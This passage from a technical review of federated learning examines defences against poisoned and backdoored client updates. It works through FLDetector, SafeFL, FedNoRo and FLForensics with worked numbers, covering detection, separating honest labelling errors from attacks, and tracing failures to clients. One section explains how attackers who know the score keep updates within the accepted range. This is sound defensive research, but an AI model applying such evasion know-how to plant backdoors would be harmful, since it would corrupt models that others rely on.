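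In the example, the smallest allowed cluster has four members. The five ordinary clients point within about 13 degrees of one another. The corrupted client is 42 degrees from the nearest of them and the client with rare data is 66 degrees away, so both would most likely fall outside the cluster. The server would then exclude the corrupted client but also lose the rare class. Averaging the remaining clients gives (0.98, 0.20), which moves the second parameter exactly as far as plain averaging did with the attacker present.

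FLAME assumes that honest clients form one majority group. A federation of 60 hospitals that treat adults and 40 that treat children could easily form two, and FLAME would then reject all 40 children's hospitals. The assumption seems to have failed less severely in Dou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with no attackers, where FLAME rejected an average of 43% of the honest clients per round. About half of each client's data in that test came from one class, which is much less skewed than the data of clients with only two digits in McMahan and colleagues' MNIST experiment.

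Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, that most defences give the remaining clients equal weight after removing suspected ones. If the removal has changed the mix of classes, equal weights do not restore it.

### Consistency with the client's own past

An honest client with unusual data is unusual in the same way every round, so it helps to compare a client with itself. *FLDetector* (2022) predicts what each client should send, given what it sent last time and how the global model has moved since. Write $g_i^t$ for client $i$'s gradient in round $t$, which is its update without the step size and with the sign reversed. The prediction is

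$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of the loss's curvature. The server computes it from recent changes in the global model and in the combined update, and uses the same estimate for every client. The client's suspicion score is its prediction error as a share of everyone's errors, averaged over the last $N$ rounds:

$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \frac{\|\hat g_i^{t-r} - g_i^{t-r}\|}{\sum_k \|\hat g_k^{t-r} - g_k^{t-r}\|}$$

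FLDetector then checks whether the scores form more than one group, using a statistic that compares how tightly they cluster with how tightly random scores would. If there is more than one group, it splits the clients in two, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training.

As an example of what the score detects, suppose a one-parameter global model moves from $w = 0$ to $w = 0.5$, and the curvature is 1.

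- An honest client's data pull the model towards 2, so its loss is $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$ and its gradient is $w - 2$. It sends −2 and then −1.5. The prediction was −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the error is zero.
- An attacker who makes up numbers sends 3 and then −1. The prediction was 3.5, so the error is 4.5.
- A client with wrong labels trains normally, but its data pull the model towards −2. Its gradient is $w + 2$, so it sends 2 and then 2.5. The prediction was 2.5, and the error is zero again.

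The client with wrong labels pulls the model in the opposite direction from the honest one but gets the same perfect score. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* claims more generally that FLDetector "fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning attacks", in which clients corrupt their data but follow the training procedure. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates don't follow from any fixed dataset, but the updates of a client with poisoned data do follow from one. *FLDetector*'s attack model covers only clients that send something other than their true gradient.

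For a simple classifier, one can see the labels drop out of the calculation. In a linear model with the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient from one example with features $x$ is $(p - y)x^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ encodes the label. Between two rounds, this gradient changes by

$$(p_t - y)x^\top - (p_{t-1} - y)x^\top = (p_t - p_{t-1})x^\top$$

The label cancels, so the update from the clinic with the swapped diagnosis codes changes between any two global models exactly as it would have with correct codes. In deep networks the label cancels only partly, but the clinic's updates still come from a fixed loss function, so they are about as predictable as any other client's.

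FLDetector uses one curvature estimate for all clients, so it makes bad predictions for a client whose loss curves differently from the average. Suppose the shared estimate is 1 but an honest client's curvature is 3. If the model moves by 0.5 between two rounds, the client's gradient changes by 1.5, the prediction allows for 0.5, and the error is 1.0. Poisoned data could cause such an error and lead FLDetector to flag the client, but so could unusual honest data. Predictions also get worse when clients train for several passes on random batches, or when a client's previous update is many rounds old, as it usually is for a phone that joins 4% of rounds.

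Dou and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are reasonably consistent with this. FLDetector classified every client correctly when the attackers enlarged their updates. When some attackers did that and others split a backdoor trigger among themselves, it classified 69% correctly, about the same as if it had flagged no clients. With no attackers, it classified 65% correctly.

### Behaviour on data the server controls

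A server can also test each client's model on some examples. This measures something closer to what the operator cares about and does not depend on how the client produced its update, but the examples can be hard to get. Raza and colleagues add that plain accuracy is an unreliable score, since an honest client with little data may have a poor model, and an attacker who has the test examples can train on them.

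Dou and colleagues' method, SafeFL, makes its own examples from the history of the global model:

1. For the first 25 rounds (30 for some datasets), the server clusters the clients' models, averages only the largest cluster, and saves each resulting global model.
2. It picks two saved models $\Delta = 15$ rounds apart, $w^\alpha$ and $w^{\alpha+\Delta}$. It then adjusts a set of 100 synthetic examples $(X, Y)$ so that training on them from $w^\alpha$ for 15 steps ends as close as possible to $w^{\alpha+\Delta}$:
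$$\min_{X,Y} \|\hat w(X,Y) - w^{\alpha+\Delta}\|^2$$
3. It repeats this 5,000 times for CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen pairs. The examples need not look like real photographs. They only have to make honest and corrupted models perform differently.
4. In every later round, client $i$'s score $l_i$ is the loss of its model on the synthetic examples.

One version, SafeFL-ML, keeps the clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. The other, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster. Dou and colleagues prefer clustering because the median rule flags half of the clients every round, however similar their losses are. However, a rule that flags 50 of 100 clients, 30 of them corrupted, can classify at most 80% correctly, which contradicts the 89 to 95% detection accuracy they report for SafeFL-ML on CIFAR-10 under attack. The SafeFL-CL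 results do not have this problem, and its reported accuracy of 95 to 100% on the same tests is the best of any method they ran.

SafeFL depends on the majority assumption because its first step does. If the largest cluster in the early rounds leaves out clients with rare classes, the saved models will have learned little about those classes and the synthetic examples will not represent them. Those clients could then score badly for the rest of training, since the server creates the examples only once. Like test accuracy, the score may miss a backdoor unless the attacker enlarges the update enough to disturb the rest of the model.

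Raza and colleagues instead assume that a public dataset exists with examples of every class, as it may in medicine. The server trains a reference model on it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. It then trains an auditor, a classifier that learns what normal activations look like from normal examples alone. To score a client, the server runs the client's model on held-out public examples and counts the percentage $h_i$ whose activations the auditor marks as abnormal. It rejects the update if

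$$h_i > h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,|h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}|$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the same percentages for the reference model on the public data it trained on and on the held-out part, and $\alpha$ sets the tolerance. With $h_{\text{train}} = 5\%$, $h_{\text{test}} = 8\%$ and $\alpha = 1$, the server rejects clients above 11%. This threshold doesn't depend on how many clients are corrupted, a real advantage over Krum, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of clients. It does depend on honest clients' models behaving like one trained on the public data. Raza and colleagues tested it on classifying heart signals and human activities; Dou and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

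MASA, the method in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024), gives each client's model a trial unlearning. The server takes a copy and trains it to get worse at the main task. The idea is that parameters serving a backdoor are less active on the main task, so a backdoored model should lose its ability along a different path from a clean one. The server adds up the losses along the way. If $A_i$ is the total for client $i$, a median deviation score of the usual kind is

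$$m_i = \frac{|A_i - \text{med}(A)|}{\text{spread}(A)}$$

with the spread measured, for example, by the standard deviation. Clients with a high score are out. (This unlearning is only a test on a copy. It removes nobody's influence from the global model.)

Clients with different data would also unlearn differently, so MASA first mixes global information into each local model to make honest ones behave more alike. This presumably has a limit, because mixing in more of the global model makes the corrupted models look more alike too. MASA also suits backdoors better than wrong labels. The swapped diagnosis codes damage the main task directly, so the parameters responsible are active on that task and MASA's basic observation doesn't apply. Dou and colleagues did not include MASA among the seven detectors they compared with SafeFL, so their 2025 test doesn't show how it ranks.

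### Scores that rely on the clients' own reports

Some methods ask clients to report a number along with their updates. This needs very little computation, and the server can follow the number without examining anyone's parameters. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, from January 2026, watches each client's reported training loss $\ell_i^t$ and computes its relative change:

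$$\delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may mean poisoning. It also flags a client whose loss barely changes while still being high, which may mean that the client isn't really training. Instead of excluding a flagged client, the server reduces its weight for a fixed number of rounds and then restores it if nothing else happens. The memory is there to stop attackers from alternating between good and bad rounds.

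The test used MNIST and five clients, one of them malicious, over 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 with plain averaging. This result is hard to interpret because the attack consists of altering the reported loss, which plain averaging never uses. The malicious client's update must therefore have been harmful too, in some way that the paper doesn't explain. Even if the result holds up, a malicious client can evade the score by reporting a loss that falls smoothly. The clinic with the swapped codes would not need to misreport its loss, which falls normally as the model learns its wrong labels.

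In *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) score clients by confidence instead. Each client converts the loss on each of its training examples into a confidence value, which is 1 when the model does no better than guessing evenly among the classes and rises as the loss falls. It sends the average to the server. The server rescales the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, splits the clients into two groups with k-means clustering, and treats the less confident group as malicious. Because the rule flags the less confident group whatever its size, it can in principle work when most clients are corrupted. Li and colleagues report better accuracy and stability than existing methods with up to 75% malicious clients.

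K-means with two groups always splits the clients in two, even when all of them are honest. Suppose five honest clients have average confidences of 1.50, 1.51, 1.52, 1.53 and 1.60. Rescaling turns these into 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and k-means separates the last client from the other four. The server then discards four honest clients because the fifth is slightly more confident. To prevent this kind of error, FLDetector checks whether there is more than one group. Clients with rare data are also likely to be in the less confident group, since the global model starts out worse on their examples.

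### Combining scores

Since the scores fail in different places, it is natural to add several together. Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *SecureFed*, compute a trust score with three parts:

$$T_c = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{A_c}{\tau^*}\right) + \beta\left(1 - \frac{L_c}{\max L}\right) + \gamma\,\frac{G_c}{\max G}$$

Here $A_c$ measures how unusual client $c$'s update is after the server compresses it to a few dimensions, $\tau^*$ is a threshold, $L_c$ is the loss of the client's model on a validation set, and $G_c$ is the size of its update. The server sorts clients into three trust zones and gives each zone its own weight.

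The last term seems to be a mistake. It rewards clients for large updates, on the view that small ones may signal manipulation, but backdoor attackers commonly enlarge theirs. If honest updates have size 1 and an attacker's has size 10, the attacker gets the full $\gamma$ and each honest client gets a tenth of it. The other two terms may outweigh this, but then the third only adds noise. The experiment did not test for this problem, because its attackers flipped labels. It used 20 clients with similar data for three rounds on MNIST. With 48% malicious clients, accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 84.4% for plain averaging. With 30%, the gain was 0.4 percentage points. These results don't show how the method performs on non-IID data, where a combined score would be most useful.

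Parsa and colleagues let training choose the weights. After each round the server sends out a trial model and every client returns its loss $f_i$ and a new gradient. Client $i$'s weight $v_i$ then changes to

$$h_i = v_i + \alpha\beta\; g_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j v_j\,\tilde g_j\Big) - \beta f_i$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient before the trial step, the $\tilde g_j$ are the new gradients, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the weighted new gradient, and loses weight if its loss is high. The server keeps the $s$ largest values, sets the rest to zero, and adjusts what remains so that the weights sum to one and none exceeds a cap. In one MNIST test with very uneven data and 40% malicious clients, honest clients settled at stable weights and the malicious ones stayed near zero.

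This is a more principled way to combine agreement with performance than adding up three hand-set terms, and Parsa and colleagues report that it does best with very uneven data and many malicious clients. However, the formula uses losses that clients report, which a malicious client can falsify, though the agreement term offers some protection. It also reduces the weight of clients with high loss, which will often include an honest client whose rare class the model has not yet learned. The cap keeps the weight from concentrating on a few clients, but that honest client can still be excluded. The operator also has to choose $s$, which amounts to guessing how many clients to exclude.

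### Attackers who know the score

An attacker who knows which score the server uses can try to keep each update within the range where honest updates fall. This range widens as the honest clients differ more. In the two-parameter example, honest cosines run from 0.29 to 1, so the server must accept any update scoring at least 0.29 to keep every honest client. If all six honest clients had similar data, the cut-off could be above 0.9, and the corrupted update at 0.67 would be rejected.

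A score limits even an attacker it does not catch, because keeping each update within the accepted range reduces the harm that update can do. The attacker then needs more rounds or more clients to have the same effect. Combining different kinds of scores should narrow the range further, since an update must then look normal in direction, in consistency and in its effect on test data. But a client that trains honestly on subtly wrong data may pass all of these checks without trying to evade them.

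Raza and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole detection system, including the auditor and its verdicts, and can tamper with everything except the auditor and the public dataset. Dou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every client's model and the server's aggregation rule. Under their adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the seven older detectors classified between 70 and 85% of clients correctly, where flagging nobody would give 70%. Because attackers may also behave well in some rounds, Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client only for the current round and score it afresh in the next, so a wrongly flagged client can rejoin. As a result, the server never has the final list of corrupted clients that unlearning needs.

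## Telling honest labelling errors from attacks

A detector that flags the clinic with the swapped diagnosis codes has found a corrupted client but not an attacker. The clinic would presumably correct its labels if told about the mistake, and the rest of its data is fine. If the server expels it like an attacker, the federation loses good data over an error the clinic could have fixed.

### How honest clients get labels wrong

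*Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022) attributes wrong labels, or label noise, to differences in clients' labelling systems, expertise and willingness to label correctly. For example, one hospital's guidelines may class a borderline lesion as benign and another's as malignant. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) add in *FedNoRo* that labelling medical images takes time and expertise, so hospitals may use non-professionals or automatic tools, which make mistakes. A faulty sensor can also produce an image so poor that a competent annotator mislabels it.

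Honest labelling errors are rarely spread evenly. To simulate them, Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on each noisy client's correct data. They then mislabelled mostly the examples that were hardest for the network to classify, and favoured wrong labels with a high predicted probability. Hard examples therefore tend to get the label of a similar class, as they would from a human annotator.

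Most experiments use simpler errors. In symmetric noise, a mislabelled example is equally likely to get any of the other labels. In pairwise noise, annotators confuse each class with one particular other class. Random errors do less damage because they are spread thinly. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a class is wrong and there are $C$ classes, symmetric noise gives each wrong label a share of $\varepsilon/(C-1)$. The correct label is still the most common one as long as

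$$1-\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \varepsilon < 1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. With pairwise noise, all the errors go to one class, so the limit is 50%. The clinic is well past that limit, because all its labels for the two swapped codes are wrong.

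*Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) tests random labelling errors and "cyclic" ones, in which each label from 1 to $k - 1$ becomes the next label and label $k$ becomes label 1. When $k = 2$, labels 1 and 2 are swapped, as at the clinic. Accuracy fell markedly as the errors increased, whereas uneven but correctly labelled client data only made learning less efficient.

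Both honest clients and attackers can make systematic labelling errors. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) describes attackers who relabel examples from a source class as a target class, such as "spam" as "non-spam". Experiments often treat random errors as honest and systematic ones as malicious. For instance, *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) simulates poor-quality clients by replacing 50% or 80% of their labels with other labels chosen at random, and label-flipping attackers by changing class 1 to class 0. A detector tuned on this distinction would treat an honest clinic with systematic labelling errors as an attacker.

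### Finding the clients with wrong labels

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. Early in training, a mislabelled example therefore usually has a high loss, so the server can look for clients whose data have high losses. But a client's average loss also depends on which classes it holds. If the global model has an average loss of 0.2 on healthy scans and 1.0 on malignant ones, which are rarer, a client with mostly malignant scans will usually have a higher average loss than one with mostly healthy scans, even if both have labelled their data correctly.

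- A general hospital with 10% malignant scans has an average loss of 0.28.
- A cancer hospital with 90% malignant scans has an average loss of 0.92, although its labels are correct.
- A second general hospital with many wrong labels has losses of 0.9 on scans labelled healthy and 1.6 on those labelled malignant. With 10% labelled malignant, its average is 0.97.

The cancer hospital looks almost as bad as the one with wrong labels. FedNoRo avoids this by comparing clients class by class:

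1. The clients train a shared model for 10 or 20 rounds with ordinary averaging. Each client adjusts its loss function so that its most common classes do not dominate.
2. Each client runs the shared model on its own data and sends the server its average loss for each class.
3. If a client has no examples of a class, the server fills the gap with the lowest loss that any client reported for it.
4. The server rescales the losses for each class to run from 0 to 1, so that difficult classes do not count for more.
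5. The server fits a two-component Gaussian mixture model and marks the group with the higher losses as noisy.

A Gaussian mixture model assumes that the points come from a few bell-shaped clusters. It estimates each cluster's centre $\mu_j$, spread $\Sigma_j$ and share of the points $\pi_j$. The probability that client $i$, with loss vector $\ell_i$, belongs to cluster $j$ is then

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(\ell_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_h \pi_h\,\mathcal{N}(\ell_i \mid \mu_h, \Sigma_h)}$$

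In the example, the cancer hospital has the same two class losses as the first general hospital, so both join the clean group. The method assumes that a class looks much the same at every hospital. Wu and colleagues justify this assumption by citing standard imaging protocols, but it might fail if one hospital scans children and the others scan adults. A two-component mixture, like k-means with two groups, can also split the clients when all their labels are correct.

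An earlier method, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FedCorr*, scores how tightly a model's predictions cluster. After local training, a model trained on correct labels gives predictions that sit close to one point per class, whereas random errors scatter them in many directions. The score estimates the number of directions. For a prediction $x$ whose $k$ nearest neighbours lie at distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the largest being $r_{\max}$, it is

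$$m(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\,(r_{\max}/r_i)}$$

Xu and colleagues look for clients with wrong labels by estimating the local intrinsic dimensionality of each prediction from the distances to its nearest neighbours. The score is higher when those distances are closer to the largest one, so distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give 1.4, while 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 give 7.1. Each client sends the average score over its data, and the server adds up these averages over several passes through the clients before fitting a mixture model to the totals. Clients with wrong labels tend to have higher totals. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, clients that join late have lower totals, so a late client with wrong labels can pass as clean.

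Wu and colleagues compared the scores on brain CT scans divided among 20 clients, six of which had wrong labels on 30 to 50% of their data. Their reported rates imply that FedCorr's score caught all six but also flagged five of the 14 honest clients. A score based on average confidence caught one noisy client and flagged 11 honest ones. FedNoRo caught 99.7% of the noisy clients, and 98.8% of its flags were correct. FedNoRo did much better, but the team tested the competing scores on the kind of uneven data that FedNoRo was designed for.

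With eight noisy clients, FedNoRo raised no false alarms but caught only 90% of the noisy clients on average. The mixture model's result depends on its random starting point, and Wu and colleagues repeated the fit 10,000 times. About 89% of the runs seem to have found exactly the right clients, and the averages imply that the rest found only about one of the eight. An operator should therefore compare the results from many starts instead of relying on one.

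The clinic's swap would probably escape FedCorr's score. A model learns consistently swapped codes as easily as correct ones, so its predictions cluster just as tightly. *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi et al., 2026) has the same problem. Each client finds the main direction of its feature vectors for every class and reports how similar these directions are. Random errors mix the classes and make the directions more alike, but a complete swap only exchanges the names of two classes, so the reported numbers stay the same. Gholami and colleagues tested only symmetric noise and left asymmetric noise to future work.

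The clinic's swapped codes should show up in FedNoRo's losses, because those are computed with the shared model. If most other clients use the right codes, the shared model will predict those, and the clinic will have a high loss on only the two swapped classes. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) adopts FedNoRo's per-class losses and two-component mixture.

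Finding noisy clients by their loss does not help much when every client is noisy. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedRG*, split CIFAR-10 very unevenly among ten clients and mislabelled 40% of each client's examples. When each client confused its own pairs of classes, plain averaging reached 44.4% accuracy, FedNoRo 46.7% and FedCorr 40.4%. Their method, FedRG, reached 61.5%. It learns image features without labels, groups similar images, and checks whether each label fits its group. The comparison is a bit unfair to FedNoRo and FedCorr, which need some clean clients to learn from. The results for five methods are also identical under two different kinds of random noise, which suggests a copying error.

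### Three causes of a high loss

A client can have a high loss because its labels are wrong, because its data are rare but correct, or because it is attacking. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows why remedies for the first two conflict. Methods that help clients with rare data give more weight to those with high losses, which also amplifies wrong labels. Methods that protect against wrong labels give high-loss clients less weight and so neglect the rare data. Which group has the higher loss depends on how rare the data are and how many labels are wrong, and the two groups' ranges of loss can overlap completely.

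FedPCA adds a measure that ignores the labels. Client $k$ runs the global model on its data, groups the resulting features into clusters, and computes how far apart the clusters lie:

$$S_k = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{C} n_{k,j}\,\|\bar\mu_k - \tilde\mu_{k,j}\|^2}{C-1}$$

Here $\tilde\mu_{k,j}$ is the centre of cluster $j$, $n_{k,j}$ is its number of examples, and $\bar\mu_k$ is the average of all the client's features. A high $S_k$ means that the model separates the client's examples well, so if the loss is also high, the labels are probably wrong. Rare data that the model has not yet learned gives a high loss but a low $S_k$. The server fits a three-component mixture model to the pairs of loss and $S_k$, and treats the group whose loss is unexpectedly high for its $S_k$ as mislabelled.

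| Cause | Loss on the client's own labels | Separation without labels | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but correct data | High | Low | Loss falls as the model learns the rare class |
| Honest labelling errors | High in the affected classes | High | The client can find the errors and explain where they came from |
| Label-flipping attack | High in the affected classes | High | False reports, enlarged updates, or no correction after a warning |

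The clients compute both numbers themselves, so an attacker can report the values of a client with common data. Even accurate numbers cannot distinguish the cases in the last two rows, because the labels can be identical.

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* tries to separate unreliable clients from malicious ones using only their updates. For each client, the server keeps the average of its last few updates and the sum of all its updates. It compares these histories to classify clients as malicious, unreliable or normal, then excludes the malicious ones and scales down the weight of the unreliable ones. The paper reports that this works with up to 47.5% malicious and 10% unreliable clients. However, its unreliable clients have poor images, not wrong labels, and it counts every label flip as an attack, so it would exclude the clinic along with the attackers.

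Attackers with a common target tend to send similar updates, which may reveal that they are coordinating. But two clinics that bought the same faulty software would also send similar updates, so the operator would need to ask about their suppliers before drawing conclusions.

### A label-flipping experiment

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested how label flipping affects the client that does it. Three simulated clients shared an intrusion detector, a classifier that marks network traffic as harmless or as an attack. The data came from CICIDS2017, a standard labelled traffic dataset. For each type of attack, one main client received 60% of the examples and the rest were shared out. Attacks made up at least 10% of every client's traffic.

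Each of the three clients trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the answer. The server pooled all the trees without averaging. One client flipped a share of its labels while the other two stayed honest, and the researchers measured accuracy on a shared test set.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy of the shared model | Accuracy of the attacker's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
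| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The shared model barely changed because the 200 honest trees outvoted the attacker's 100. Muallem and colleagues attribute this protection to voting and expect an averaged model to suffer more. They propose that the server test each client's model on held-out data, which would expose an attacker that flips 40% or more of its labels. When the attacker flipped 20%, its model's accuracy fell by only 0.14 percentage points, which would be hard to notice among clients with different data.

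The 84% accuracy with 60% of labels flipped is odd, because a two-class model trained on mostly wrong labels should give mostly wrong answers. Attack traffic makes up roughly 20% of the dataset, so a model that classified everything as harmless would score about 80%. The result would be easier to understand if the flips had mainly affected attack traffic, but the paper describes flipping a random selection of all labels. Muallem and colleagues acknowledge that the result rests on a single simulation.

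Even if the figures are correct, the drop in accuracy shows only that a client's labels are wrong, not that anyone flipped them on purpose.

### Keeping an honest client's good data

If the client is honest, the operator can often fix the labels or reduce their effect instead of removing the client. Gholami and colleagues' results show how much data an operator can waste by removing clients. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among ten clients, seven of which had random wrong labels. They compared plain averaging over all ten, removing the seven, and FedSIR, which relabels examples and reduces the weight of noisy clients.

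| Wrong labels at noisy clients | Plain averaging, all ten | Seven clients removed | FedSIR, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| 60% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 40.2% | 78.7% | 83.2% |

With correct labels everywhere, plain averaging reached 86.8%. Removing the noisy clients did more harm than their errors when 30% of the labels were wrong, and about as much at 60%. But in the most uneven split, removing them did no harm. Training on the clean clients alone reached 76.9%, compared with 76.3% for all ten clients with correct labels. So the loss from removing clients depends on what data they held.

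Relabelling keeps the most data. In FedCorr, each noisy client locally fits a mixture model to its examples' losses to separate likely errors from likely correct labels. It then relabels the highest-loss examples with the global model's predictions, but only where those predictions are confident enough. *Federated Noisy Client Learning* (2021) relabels a client's data only if the detector has flagged that client in more than a set share of rounds. In *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (2024), training adjusts both the model and an estimate of each example's true label.

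Xu and colleagues tested FedCorr on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, each with a 60% chance of being noisy, which meant having random labels on at least half of its data. FedCorr reached 92.5% accuracy and plain averaging 81.2%. Without the relabelling step, FedCorr still reached 91.8%, so most of the gain came from its other parts. On Clothing1M, a million clothing images with real labelling errors, the gain over plain averaging was only about two percentage points (72.6% against 70.5%). This suggests that these methods handle real errors less well than tests with random errors would lead one to expect.

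Relabelling data with the global model can also destroy the examples that make a client valuable. If the model has learned a rare class poorly, it may assign a common label with high confidence to a correctly labelled example of that class. The clinic can avoid this risk, because once its staff know about the swap, they can exchange the two codes in the database and correct every label.

Clients can instead drop suspicious examples on their own devices. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans with 300 wrong labels, and a filter catches 90% of the wrong labels but also flags 10% of the correct ones. The clinic drops 340 scans and keeps 660, of which 30 are still wrong. Removing the whole clinic would lose all 700 correctly labelled scans. But if the 70 correct scans it drops include most of its rare cases, the federation may still lose the data it most needed from the clinic.

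Down-weighting requires no decision about individual examples. FedNoRo multiplies a noisy client's weight by $e^{-D}$, where $D$ runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the distance between the client's model and the nearest clean client's model. In the brain-scan test with eight noisy clients, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) was 66.6% with equal treatment, 69.7% with the noisy clients removed, and 69.3% with down-weighting. It rose to 70.7% when the down-weighted clients also learned from the global model's predictions. On skin images, the corresponding figures were 61.2%, 64.9%, 65.7% and 66.0%. The combined method was only about one percentage point more accurate than removal in each test. Down-weighting is a poor defence against attackers, because even the most distant client keeps 37% ($e^{-1}$) of its normal weight.

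All these remedies change what the client contributes from now on. They do not directly remove what the model learned from the wrong labels in earlier rounds. An honest client can help with that as well, through sample-level unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen examples and keeps the rest. For the simple linear classifier described earlier, the gradient from one example is $(p-y)x^\top$. If the client used the wrong label $\tilde y$, the error in the gradient is

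$$(p-\tilde y)x^\top - (p-y)x^\top = (y-\tilde y)x^\top$$

The model's prediction $p$ cancels, so the client can calculate this error from its list of wrong labels without any stored models. The server could then work out how far the errors directly pushed the model in each round.

Subtracting the errors' total contribution would usually overshoot, because later training undoes part of the damage. Suppose the errors pushed a parameter by 0.01 in each of 100 rounds, 1.00 in total. If the step size times the curvature is 0.1, the parameter ends only 0.10 from where it would have been without the errors. If the product is 0.001, it ends 0.95 away. The server would need to know the curvature to choose the right correction.

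A simpler option is for the client to correct its labels and keep training with the others. The clinic's corrected examples are the ones that train the model to undo the swap. The studies above measure accuracy after labels are corrected during training, not how much of the old error remains. An operator could measure the remaining error with the interclass confusion test, which deliberately introduces swaps of this kind.

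The server should check a client's claim that it has fixed its labels. It can keep the client's weight low for some rounds and compute the per-class losses again. If the labels are now correct, the loss on the two swapped codes should fall towards that of the other clients. This check relies on losses that the client reports, so the operator should also test the client's model on held-out examples of those two classes.

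## Tracing a failure after deployment back to the clients that caused it

If a backdoor or the clinic's swapped codes get past every check during training, the server releases a damaged model, and the operator learns of the problem only when someone notices a wrong answer. The operator then has one misclassified input, the label the model gave it, and whatever records the server kept. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) presents FLForensics, a method that uses the saved checkpoints to identify the clients responsible.

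### How the first suspicious input comes to light

FLForensics starts from an input that a user or an automatic detector has already found. A user may notice it when the application that relies on the model goes wrong. The detector STRIP blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which tends to happen when a trigger controls the prediction. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a language model's wrong answers to passages in its prompt, lists similar routes: users report the answer, a fact-checking system or attack detector flags it, or developers find it while testing.

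A backdoor may never cause a failure that the operator notices. The attacker chooses when to present the trigger and may use it only a few times. Whoever presents it usually wants the wrong answer, so a spammer whose message gets through the filter will not report it. When an intrusion detector marks hostile traffic as harmless, it raises no alert, so probably nobody looks at that traffic again.

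Even if someone sees the error, they may mistake it for an ordinary one. With no attack, the CIFAR-10 model in the FLForensics experiments classified 83.7% of test images correctly. If it handled 10,000 images a day and ten carried a trigger, those ten errors would be mixed in with about 1,630 ordinary ones. The clinic's swapped codes would probably come to light sooner, because they affect ordinary patients and nobody is hiding them.

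The operator needs the input on which the model failed as well as a report of the failure. For a medical model, the hospital would have to send the patient's scan to the server or compute the necessary gradients itself using every saved global model.

### Measuring each client's influence on one error

Let $x$ be the misclassified input and $y$ the wrong label. The loss $\ell(x, y; w)$ is low when the model with parameters $w$ confidently gives $x$ the label $y$. Whatever planted the error therefore lowered this loss during training. For one round, a first-order approximation of the change is

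$$\ell(x,y;w_{t+1}) - \ell(x,y;w_t) \approx \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

Adding up the rounds gives the total fall in the loss. To divide it among the clients, FLForensics treats each client's update as if it alone had moved the model in that round. Client $i$'s influence score is

$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega,\; i \in S_t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot \Delta_t^i$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of check points, $S_t$ the clients that took part in round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ the server's step size. Suppose that at one check point the gradient is (−2, 1) and the step size is 1. A client that sent (0.6, −0.8) adds 2 to its score, because its update lowered the loss on the wrong label. A client that sent (−0.6, 0.8) subtracts 2. In the experiments, the server first rescales every update to length 1, so that a client's score does not depend on how large its updates were.

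Honest clients can also have high scores. Suppose a backdoor makes the model read any digit with a small patch as a 0. Honest clients that hold mostly 0s also make the model more likely to answer "0", so their scores are high too. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, $s_i'$, with the same formula and label $y$ but a different input $x'$ that has no trigger, by default an image of random pixels. An honest client with many 0s makes the model more likely to answer "0" on both inputs, whereas an attacker mainly does so on the one with the patch.

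The calculation is cheap compared with training. With 150 check points and 100 clients, the server computes 300 gradients and 30,000 dot products.

*TraceFL* (2023) assigns responsibility differently, by finding the neurons that mattered most for a given prediction and measuring how much each client contributed to them in the global model. Any ranking by influence must still distinguish attackers from honest clients that hold many examples of the predicted label, which is the purpose of the second score in FLForensics.

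### From scores to flagged clients

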